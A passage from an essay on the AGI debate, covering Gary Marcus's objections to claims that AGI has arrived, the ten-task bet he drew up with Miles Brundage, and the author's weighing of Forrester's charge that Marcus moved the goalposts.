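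Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and his co-authors had already responded to the *Nature* comment by Chen and his colleagues. Their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argued that impressive performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This is a fair objection to a case that relies on a few benchmarks, but it has less force against one built on many different kinds of work, which depends on how wide the range is and how well the system performs across it.

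Marcus also referred to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up for a bet on what AI could do by the end of 2027. They proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy that accepts that AGI has arrived, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He helped develop the definition that compares machines with a well-educated adult, but Forrester thinks several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

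The accusation of moving the goalposts is only partly fair, because Marcus and Brundage did not invent the tasks in response to Astra. But if the tasks are as hard as Forrester says, most people would fail them too. Success at eight of them could then be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failure would not show that a system lacks it.
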